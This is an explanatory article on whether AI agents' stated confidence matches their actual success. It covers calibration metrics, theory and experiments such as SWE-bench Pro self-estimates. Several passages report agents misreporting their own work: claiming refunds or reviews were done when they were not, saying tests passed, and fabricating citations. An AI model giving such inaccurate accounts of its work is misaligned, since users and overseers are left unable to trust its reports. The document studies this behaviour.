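# How far AI agents' confidence matches their correctness, and why pilots have been paused over accuracy

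## What an agent's confidence is and how it is compared with its results

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, and acting on what they return. When it stops, it normally writes a closing message, and the person who set the task has to decide whether to believe it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an agent serving airline customers in a simulation that told a customer in its closing message that the reservation was up to date and a $686 refund was on its way to the card. The airline's database had no record of this. Nothing had crashed and no error had appeared, so a real customer would have thought the matter was closed.

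That message contained no percentage, but a customer who relies on it treats it as certain, and that certainty can be compared with the facts. The comparison uses two terms, trajectory and success. A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's steps on one attempt at a task, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write as a starting state followed by alternating actions and observations: (s₀, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …). Success is a single value for the whole trajectory, 1 if it met the task's requirements and 0 if it didn't, so an agent that takes ten sensible steps but leaves the refund unpaid scores 0. In tau2-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks that Advani used, a program compares the final database state with the state the task called for. Where no program can do this, a person or another model has to grade the work, and graders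 make mistakes too.

An agent's confidence is a number between 0 and 1 used as an estimate of its probability of success. It can be measured before the agent starts, after any step, or at the end.

### Where the number comes from

The most direct way to get a confidence figure is for the user, or the program that runs the agent, to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100. Researchers call this verbalized confidence. It takes little extra computation and works with any model that follows instructions, but the figures tend to bunch around a few values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had the model Qwen3-32B label sentences by sentiment and state its confidence in each label. It used eight different values over the whole dataset, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.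 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures bunched in the same way. Both models are old by now, and labelling a sentence is much simpler than an agent's work, so the exact numbers probably don't carry over to agents, but the practical problem might. A user who wanted to raise accuracy on the accepted labels from 97.9% to 98.7% had to reject 39.7% of all labels instead of 23.6%, because the model never stated a confidence value that would allow a cutoff in between.

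Token probabilities offer a finer scale. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one before choosing it. If the answer is a one-word label, the probability of that word can serve as the confidence. For longer answers *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses the average over all T tokens of the answer y to a question x:

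p̂ = (1/T) · Σₜ P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

These numbers vary smoothly and come with the answer without extra computation, but they measure the probability of a particular wording. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, and as Lin and colleagues point out, a model can spread its probability over several phrasings of a fact even when it is fully confident in that fact. Agents add a further problem, because "your refund is on its way" can be a very probable sentence at the end of a customer-service conversation whether or not the database records a refund. Merdjanovska and colleagues also combined the two approaches by asking for a stated figure and weighting its possible digits by their token probabilities. On the same datasets, this gave at least 630 distinct values, while the plain figures gave at most twelve.

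Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question several times, with a setting that lets the answers vary, and count how often they agree. Four samples cost about four times as much as one and yield only a handful of possible scores. For an agent, each sample is a whole trajectory, which is slow and expensive to run, and some trajectories include real actions, such as issuing a refund, that shouldn't be repeated just to check the first result. It can also be hard to tell whether two different sequences of actions amount to the same answer. Agreement measures only repeatability, so a model with a fixed misconception will repeat it every time and get a high confidence score.

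Most users see none of these numbers. They see "done", and if they act on it without checking, they are in effect treating it as 100% confidence. Advani examined 9,876 tau2-bench trajectories from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found 1,730 failures. In 616 of the failures, or 36%, the closing message said the work was complete. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases, and a hand check of 200 agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases. False reports occurred in about 6% of all trajectories, so most reports of completion in this setting were presumably true, but users can't tell from the wording which ones are false.

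Sometimes an agent's report of success carries no information about whether it succeeded. In AppWorld, a second benchmark in the same paper, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", so the field showed only that the program had reached its end. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes a similar problem in embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. Some reported success after making no progress. Either the model misjudged the state of the task or it used the report as its default way to exit, and the experiment could not distinguish the two. If the second explanation is right, the report did not reflect any estimate of success and can't be used to measure confidence.

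Newer models still have this problem. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave file reviews to twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6, and used the tool calls to check which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, although the collections were small enough for the commercial models to take in at once. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim to have reviewed everything, 27.5% ended with no mention of the unread files, and the remaining fifth ended with the agent disclosing them. In runs with a false claim, agents missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, against 32.4% in runs where they opened every file.

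Smyth and colleagues built large, tangled collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates describe demanding reviews rather than agents' work in general. The rates also measure whether the agent did what it reported, not whether the result was right.

Evidence from ordinary use is consistent with this. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work, for example by saying that tests or a deployment had succeeded. That share grew up to April 2026, even as the number of episodes per user message fell. The data can't show how often "done" is false, because they exclude true reports and false ones that no developer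 noticed.

Of these signals, customers can obtain stated figures, repeated runs and the closing message from any commercial model. Sources contradict one another on whether token probabilities are available. Merdjanovska and colleagues (August 2026) list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock as services that do not return them, while *LLM-FACETS* (2026) names OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers that do. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) obtained them from OpenAI, and from Google's Gemini through the Vertex AI cloud service, but not through Gemini's own interface.

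Whether OpenAI's customers can get token probabilities probably depends on the model and its settings. The reference page for one of OpenAI's interfaces, *Create chat completion*, says that support for parameters differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Unverified posts on OpenAI's forum are consistent with this. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a customer describes losing token probabilities after moving from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer switched reasoning off before requesting them. Another, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, got them from gpt-5.4 with reasoning off but had trouble with the smaller gpt-5.4-mini. Reasoning helps most on long tasks, so many customers who run agents on closed models will have to do without token probabilities. An organisation that runs an open-weight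 model on its own machines can read all of them.

### Comparing confidence with results

Suppose someone has collected N tasks, each with a confidence cᵢ and a result yᵢ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The base rate is the share of the tasks that succeeded. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the success rate at every level:

Pr(y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every value p that the agent uses

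So of the tasks given 80%, 80% succeed. Real data seldom fit exactly, and the usual measure of the misfit is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the tasks into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence cₖ and success rate sₖ in each group k, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of tasks nₖ in its group:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |sₖ − cₖ|

ECE ignores the direction of the error. Overconfidence keeps it: this is the mean confidence minus the base rate, when the difference is positive.

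Discrimination is a separate matter. It concerns whether successes get higher confidence than failures, regardless of what the numbers are. The standard measure, AUROC, takes every possible pair of one success and one failure and counts how often the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs where the success ranks higher + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score, finally, is the mean squared difference between confidence and result, so lower is better:

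Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

An agent gets the lowest (best) expected Brier score by honestly stating its chance of success. If a task will succeed with probability 0.4, the expected score for stating a confidence of c is 0.4(1 − c)² + 0.6c², which is smallest at c = 0.4.

As an example, two agents each attempt 100 tasks and succeed on 40. Agent A reports 80% confidence on every task, so its tasks form a single group with a gap of 0.40 between confidence and success rate, and every pair of a success and a failure is a tie. Agent B reports 90% on 50 tasks, of which 35 succeed, and 10% on the other 50, of which 5 succeed. Its 90% figure is 20 percentage points too high and its 10% figure is exactly right, so its ECE is 0.10. Of the 2,400 pairs of a success and a failure, B ranks 1,575 correctly and ties on 750. The table also includes a version of Agent A that reports 40% on every task, and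 an agent with the same results that only reports "done".

| Agent | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Done" every time, read as 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A: 80% every time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A relabelled: 40% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B: 90% or 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

The relabelled Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which 60 tasks went wrong. Agent B is somewhat overconfident but much more useful. The Brier score reflects this difference because, as Lin and colleagues explain, it has three parts: a penalty for miscalibration, a reduction for separating easy tasks from hard ones, and a fixed term that depends only on the base rate. With a base rate of 40%, the fixed term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Relabelling removes Agent A's penalty of 0.16, but Agent A still gets no reduction,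 so its score is 0.24. Agent B has a penalty of 0.02 and a reduction of 0.09, so its score is 0.17.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found an example of this with Qwen3-32B. Averaged over four datasets, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.235, while random numbers put in its place had a slightly better ECE of 0.223. But the random numbers had an AUROC of 0.482, against 0.661 for the stated confidence, so they did not help distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

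ECE also changes with the number and width of the groups, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose an agent gives 90% confidence to 50 tasks, of which 35 succeed, and 10% to another 50, of which 15 succeed. Its ECE is 0.20 if the two sets are grouped separately, but zero if all 100 tasks form one group, because the errors cancel. Small samples inflate ECE, because even a calibrated agent will show some gap by chance. AUROC can be misleadingly high for a score that only tracks the length of the trajectory, if long trajectories fail more often.

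*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) subtracts ECE and the Brier score from 1 so that higher is always better, which would turn Agent B's 0.10 and 0.17 into 0.90 and 0.83. Its printed formula for AUROC gives no credit for ties, so taken literally it would score Agent A at 0 instead of 0.5, and Agent B at 0.66 instead of 0.81. The treatment of ties can matter a lot because models often repeat the same few confidence figures.

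### Three faults under one word

People call an agent unreliable when it gets too little right (low accuracy), when its confidence does not match its results (miscalibration), or when it succeeds at a task in one run but fails it in another (inconsistency). Any of these problems can occur without the others. For example, an agent that fails every task in every run and always gives 0% as its confidence is useless, but it is perfectly calibrated and perfectly consistent.

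An agent that always reports "done" is overconfident by an amount equal to its failure rate. If a new model raises its success rate from 40% to 95%, its expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.60 to 0.05, even though the agent is no better at telling its failures from its successes. A lower ECE in a newer model may therefore mean only that the model fails less often. Showing that its confidence has become more informative requires a measure of discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures.

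Measuring an agent's outcome consistency, the degree to which it gets the same result when it repeats a task, requires running each task several times. Suppose two agents each succeed on 40 of 100 tasks, and both are run again. One succeeds on the same 40 and the other on a largely different 40. Their success rates are still equal. Rabanser and colleagues criticize evaluation by accuracy alone because it cannot distinguish predictable failure on particular tasks from random failure at the same rate.

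Inconsistency also limits how well an agent's confidence can separate its successes from its failures. If an agent has a 40% chance of success on every task, the best possible forecast before it starts is 40% each time, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, as with the relabelled Agent A. A forecast made after the run could do better, because the agent can then use its tool results.

A pilot is a limited trial of an agent on real work, with few users or a narrow set of tasks, that an organisation runs before deciding whether to extend it. If the pilot records only the success rate, agents A and B look equally poor, because each gets 40 of 100 tasks right. But the owner of Agent B could accept its 50 high-confidence results and give the other 50 tasks to staff, and only 15 wrong results would get through. With Agent A, any 50 results chosen by its confidence would include about 30 wrong ones.

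These three problems also have different remedies. Once someone has counted the results, a wrong confidence label is easy to correct, for example by reading 80% as 40%. Low accuracy requires a better model or easier tasks. If an agent is inconsistent, a successful demonstration is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed, so the owner has to repeat tasks before trusting any single result. All three measurements take more data than a short trial tends to produce. Even for Agent B's 50 high-confidence tasks, 35 successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 56% and 81%. The agent's stated 90% was therefore too high, but 50 tasks are too few to show by how much.

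## What theory says about confidence over many steps

An agent's confidence in each step, even when calibrated, is not enough to work out its chance of completing a task, because that chance also depends on whether errors tend to occur together. Suppose a task succeeds only if the agent gets all ten steps right, and the agent gives each step a 95% chance and does get 95% of such steps right. If errors at different steps are independent, the task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the errors all occur together, so that a run contains either ten errors or none, it succeeds 95% of the time. If no run ever contains more than one error, the ten 5% chances of failure add up, and the task succeeds only 50% of the time.

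### From single steps to the whole task

Lin and colleagues prove the general point with an agent that takes two steps, both of which depend on one toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of ½ at each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives ¼, but the task succeeds half the time. If step 1 instead succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the step confidences are still calibrated and their product is still ¼, but the task never succeeds. So the product can be too low or too high, and it is impossible to tell which from the step confidences alone.

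For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two results. It is 0 if they are independent, and 1 if the steps always succeed or fail together. With two steps at 95%, the chance can only lie between 90% and 95%, so a short task leaves little room for error. With ten steps the range is 50% to 95%.

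Multiplication does give the right answer with conditional probabilities. Let qₖ be the chance that step k succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. Then the chance R that the whole task succeeds is exactly q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T, where T is the number of steps. Step-level calibration concerns a different quantity, pₖ, the success rate of step k over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong. Proposition 2 in the same paper limits the error from using one in place of the other:

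|R − p₁p₂…p_T| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + |q₃ − p₃| + … + |q_T − p_T|

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ · √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) · √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

Here Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that the first k − 1 steps all succeed, and ρₖ is the correlation between success at step k and an error-free run up to that point. The sum starts at step 2 because nothing comes before step 1. In the ten-step example, the bound works out as follows:

| How the errors fall | Whole-task success | Product of step rates | Difference | Bound on the difference |
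|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| All in the same runs | 95% | 60% | 35 points | 45 points |
| Never two in one run | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 17 points |

The bound gets weaker on long tasks. As error-free runs become rarer, Rₖ₋₁ falls and the last factor in the formula grows, so even a small correlation produces a large gap. In a representative 20-step setting, Lin and colleagues calculate that the bound exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13. The bound is then useless, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Long tasks also leave less data for estimating the later steps. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each next step right, only about 80 of 1,000 runs will reach step 50 without an error, and only those runs can be used to estimate q₅₀. With enough finished runs, it may be simpler to compare whole-task confidence with whole-task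 results.

In practice, errors are likely to cluster, because an agent that misreads a request early on will carry the mistake into later steps. Lin and colleagues found positive correlations in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Clustering makes the product of the step success rates lower than the agent's real success rate. So if the product of an agent's stated step confidences is far above its real success rate, clustered errors alone can't be the reason, and the stated confidences themselves need checking. Stated confidences also vary from run to run, and even when calibrated, they match pₖ only on average, so multiplying them introduces another error that the bound doesn't cover.

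All of this assumes that one failed step makes the whole task fail, but agents often retry a failed tool call or change their plan. If the agent in the example corrected four out of five of its errors, only 1% of steps would leave an uncorrected error. With independent errors, the task would then succeed about 90% of the time instead of 60%.

Conversely, a task can fail even when every step does its own job. An agent booking a return trip on a fixed budget may correctly choose the best outbound flight and leave too little money for any flight back. One could avoid this by counting a step as successful only if the agent can still complete the task after it. The multiplication then works by definition, but labeling a step this way requires knowing whether a successful continuation exists, which is as hard as judging the whole task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) makes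 the same distinction, and its method trains agents to predict the final outcome instead of the correctness of the current step.

The proof therefore shows that even good confidence figures for individual steps can't simply be multiplied to get a figure for the whole task. It doesn't show that agents misjudge whole tasks. An agent asked about the whole task could in principle allow for clustering and repairs, and only experiments can show whether it does. According to *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), existing methods typically read confidence from the last step alone. This is a doubtful alternative because it ignores what happened earlier.

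Even a correct probability of failure for the whole task isn't enough to decide whether a person should step in. Two runs may both have a 30% chance of failing, one because the agent may have opened the wrong file, which is easy to close, and the other because it may be about to email the wrong customer, which can't be undone. Lin and colleagues therefore define the value of an intervention as the expected benefit of intervening minus the expected benefit of letting the agent continue, which can differ greatly between runs with the same risk.

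### Uncertainty outside the model

Some of an agent's failures have nothing to do with its reasoning. A search tool may return an outdated page, or another customer may buy the last seat between the agent's query and its booking. Lin and colleagues argue that no amount of introspection on the model can estimate this part of the uncertainty.

The reason is that a model computes its confidence from its own parameters and the text it has received. Suppose a booking tool reports that a seat is free, but in one run out of ten someone has just bought it. The agent receives the same text in all ten runs, so it has no basis for being less confident in the run that will fail. Even an agent that makes no mistakes will succeed only 90% of the time. If it reports 99% because its own reasoning was sound, it is overconfident by 9 percentage points. Reporting 90% instead would correct that, but as with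 Agent A, the confidence still wouldn't help anyone tell good bookings from bad ones until the agent received new information.

Agents can often get that information, for example by repeating the query or checking a second source. Statisticians usually distinguish uncertainty due to noise in the task from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which more data could remove. Lin and colleagues note that this distinction is less clear when an agent can check again. Some noise still remains, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* includes it in a formal model where the same action in the same situation can lead to different results.

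Users also add uncertainty. A customer who asks an agent to cancel "my flight" may have two bookings, in which case the agent should ask which one. If the agent lacks a fact, it should look it up or hand the task to a person, and if a tool is unreliable, it should check the result elsewhere. A confidence of 60% doesn't indicate which of these responses is needed. When several agents work together, their agreement can also be misleading, because agents with similar training may make the same mistake.

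This argument limits what introspection can achieve, but it doesn't estimate how much uncertainty lies outside the model, which depends on the tools and on how quickly the data change. A benchmark whose database only the agent can change leaves out part of this uncertainty, so confidence that looks calibrated there may be too high in live use.

### Rare facts and fabrication

So far the step confidences were calibrated by assumption. There are also theoretical reasons to expect language models to produce confident falsehoods in the first place. One comes from Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They consider pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and prove a lower limit on how often the resulting model will make up facts of a certain kind. With a probability of at least 99% over the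 possible training sets,

fabrication rate ≥ M − C − 300 · (F / H) − 7 / √n

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n, the number of training documents. C is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of true facts of this kind, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods. When the training set is large and falsehoods far outnumber facts, the last two terms are close to zero. A calibrated model must then fabricate at a rate close to M or higher.

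The proof relies on an old statistical result, that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much of the next sample will be new. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this result to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, then roughly 20% of the birthdays in fresh text will be new to the model. A model that imitates such text well will also produce unseen birthdays about 20% of the time. But there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and nothing in the training data helps the model choose, so nearly all of these birthdays will be false.

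"Calibrated" here means that a model produces claims about as often as they occur in real text. The usual meaning is that stated confidence matches the success rate. A model that invents a birthday and says it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right is calibrated in the usual sense. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the later paper, argues that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". In context, this means that they should stop imitating text where imitation produces falsehoods, which is compatible with giving honest confidence figures.

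The limit applies only to arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, not to arithmetic or to facts that the training data repeat many times. The original proof assumes error-free data, a world that doesn't change, and a model that writes without a prompt. The 2025 paper extends the result to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework counts as fact only what the source of the documents contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

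The theorem also does not make fabrication inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, explains that models can abstain when they are uncertain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a more pessimistic result by Xu and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues counter such claims with the example of a very limited system that would never fabricate. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

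The theorem concerns what a pretrained model writes from memory. Agents are less affected than it might suggest, because they can look up a reservation instead of recalling it. If a lookup fails and the agent fills in a plausible reservation number, it is writing from memory again, but the theorem can't predict how often that happens.

### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train models further to make them useful and reduce errors, a stage called post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so guessing raises its expected score whenever p is above zero.

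The incentive changes if a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the test's designer chooses. Answering then pays on average only if

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t) > 0, which is true exactly when p > t

For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2, but its formula and the journal version both give 3.) If a model is 80% sure of its answer, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% the expected score is −0.2, so it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it, as students do in an exam.

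In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine marked answers simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which models write fixes for real software and the fixes are checked against a set of tests. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a better expected score than "I don't know" whenever the search fails.

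The mathematics is simple, but it is harder to show that this incentive explains how real models behave. Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper. The journal version adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject the more cautious one. This supports the claim that accuracy scores favour guessing, but doesn't show that those scores caused the models to guess.

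### Preference training and calibration

Post-training often includes preference training. People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how this could cause overconfidence, because people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and the reward model learns to score them higher.

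Some evidence links this kind of training to worse calibration. In 2023 OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, the stage in which rewards shape its answers. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but it was less so after reinforcement learning. The comparison tested only one model, now old, on questions with four answer options. It also covers the whole stage, so it can't isolate the effect of people's preferences. Nor is it enough to support the claim in the summary of Vempala's talk that penalizing "I don't know" destroys calibration. Lin and colleagues' review of other research reports that preference training can make stated confidence less reliable and more overconfident.

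Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the incentive explanation more directly, using 900 questions in law, science and medicine and twelve open-weight models from different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the pretrained ones. A simple grader based only on the surface features of citations, not on whether they existed, scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time because they cited more.

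But before collecting data, Naboulsi also predicted that the rise would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. Models that follow an instruction to supply citations could produce the same results. To show that rewards cause fabrication, someone would have to train the same model with different rewards. The study also measured fabrication, not confidence, so it is only indirect evidence about calibration. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which preference training reduced common misconceptions, so a model could become more accurate and less well calibrated in the same round of training.

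### From single answers to agents

These experiments all used single answers. The argument about guessing also applies to agents if one treats a whole run as one answer. On SWE-bench, an agent that gives up scores 0, and so does one whose fix fails the tests, so submitting a fix can only help the score. But that explains only why an agent submits doubtful work. The tests don't grade the closing message, so the agent could add that its fix has a 40% chance of working without lowering its score. False reports of success need another explanation, such as people's preference for confident answers or a failure to check the work.

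Penalties for wrong answers also have to be applied to the probability of completing the whole task, rather than each step. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point, a failed one loses 3, and an agent may proceed whenever its confidence exceeds 75%. The ten-step agent is 95% confident at each step, so it always proceeds. If its errors are independent and it can't repair them, though, it has only a 60% chance of completing the task, and its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. It would do better to hand the task to a person at the start, but it can only make that choice if it can estimate its chance of completing the whole task.

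## Experiments that ask agents to predict their own success

Researchers can test whether agents can estimate their chance of completing a whole task by asking for a probability and then grading the work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks. The tasks require changes to existing software, averaging 107 lines across about four files, and a set of tests checks whether the result works.

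### Before, during and after the work

One copy of a model wrote the code, and another estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read files and search the project's history but could not see the test results. It made some estimates before the work began, using the task description and the existing code. It made others when the run was 25%, 50% or 75% complete, or after the run had ended, when it could read the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In a variant of this last condition, the estimator was prompted to look for bugs first.

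The table gives the mean estimates, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

In estimates made after the work, the models overstated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points. With 100 tasks, each actual success rate is uncertain by up to about 10 points either way, so chance can't explain gaps this large. Overconfidence was also more common than underconfidence. Across all methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

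GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of its own success had Brier scores of 0.33 before the work and 0.40 after it. Both are worse than the 0.23 that a constant forecast of 35%, its actual success rate, would score. Gemini and Claude also did worse than constant forecasts at their own success rates, with all three kinds of prompt.

It is much less clear whether the estimates separated successes from failures. The 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude before the work, and 0.46 to 0.70 and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. All four intervals include 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Gemini had only 22 successes to compare with its failures. Kaddour and colleagues point out that all three models did slightly better before the work, when they had less information, and call this suggestive. But even if there were no real difference, three independent comparisons would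 all differ in the same direction one time in four.

Between 25% and 75% of the way through the work, mean confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which by then was underconfident by 10 points. Confidence fell in both successful and failed runs, and the averages for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's confidence fell somewhat more in the runs that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points). Stopping every run with falling confidence would therefore have ended successful runs as well as failing ones.

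### Why a failed patch can look right

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that once the estimators saw a plausible patch, they anchored on how reasonable it looked and gave less thought to how hard the task was. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the browser's underlying software, and the estimator couldn't look up that name. After reading the patch, it judged the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

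The averages only weakly support this explanation. If patches reassured the estimators, confidence should have risen after the work, but it rose by only 3 points for GPT and fell by 3 for Claude and 22 for Gemini. The models were already far too confident before they had a patch to anchor on. Anchoring might still explain why the estimates became less informative, if they did. Testing that would require showing estimators different patches for the same task, including some that are plausible but wrong.

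*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents were overconfident under three ways of prompting them for confidence. Their figures were too high to serve as probabilities but, unlike those in Kaddour's work, were still useful for ranking. The paper offers a related explanation for the overconfidence, which is that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it. This can't be the full explanation either, since Kaddour's estimators hadn't written the patches they judged.

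A model might also rate its own work more favorably than another model's. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches. GPT gave its own patches a mean estimate of 74% and Gemini's 51%, a statistically significant difference. Gemini, however, gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both judges were overconfident about both sets of patches, so self-preference can't explain the main result. It may not explain GPT's scores either, because Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT solved more of the full set of tasks.

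*TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows that a check for self-preference can mislead. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 graded the same runs and agreed on 95.5% of those by the agent that used GPT-5.5, compared with 79.1% of those by six other agents. The judges were likely to agree on the GPT-5.5 agent's runs by chance alone, because both found no fault with most of them. After a correction for chance, agreement was lower on those runs than on the others, although the raw figures had suggested that GPT-5.5 was favouring its own runs.

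### Asking for bugs

With the bug-finding prompt, the reviewer had to look for what was wrong with a patch before estimating the chance that it was correct. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the effect with a fix for OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, that was supposed to make a book identifier appear in search results. The patch added one line to the list of fields that the program fetches. An ordinary reviewer found this consistent with the surrounding code and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer with the bug-finding prompt found that a later function would drop the field before the results reached the user. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch did fail.

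Across all tasks, the prompt lowered the mean estimate by 12 to 15 points and improved calibration for every model. The share of failed patches with an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The reviews cost about twice as much, $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. The prompt may have improved calibration by lowering confidence mainly in bad patches, which would be useful, or by lowering confidence equally in all patches, which helps calibration only because the estimates were too high.

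GPT's estimates fell about as much on successful patches (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points), and its AUROC did not improve. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successful patches and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16, which suggests that these two models found some real faults. However, the difference was not statistically significant for either model.

Kaddour and colleagues also tried lowering GPT's estimates arithmetically with Platt scaling, which uses past results to fit a curve from stated confidence to the actual chance of success. On GPT's ordinary reviews, this gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. As with the relabelled Agent A, the rescaled estimates are little help in telling which patches work. The original estimates barely separated successes from failures, so most of the rescaled ones must lie fairly close to 35%. The ECE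 would probably be higher on new tasks, since 0.01 is very low for a sample of 100. Unlike the bug-finding prompt, rescaling also requires graded results from earlier tasks, which an organisation doesn't have at the start of a pilot.

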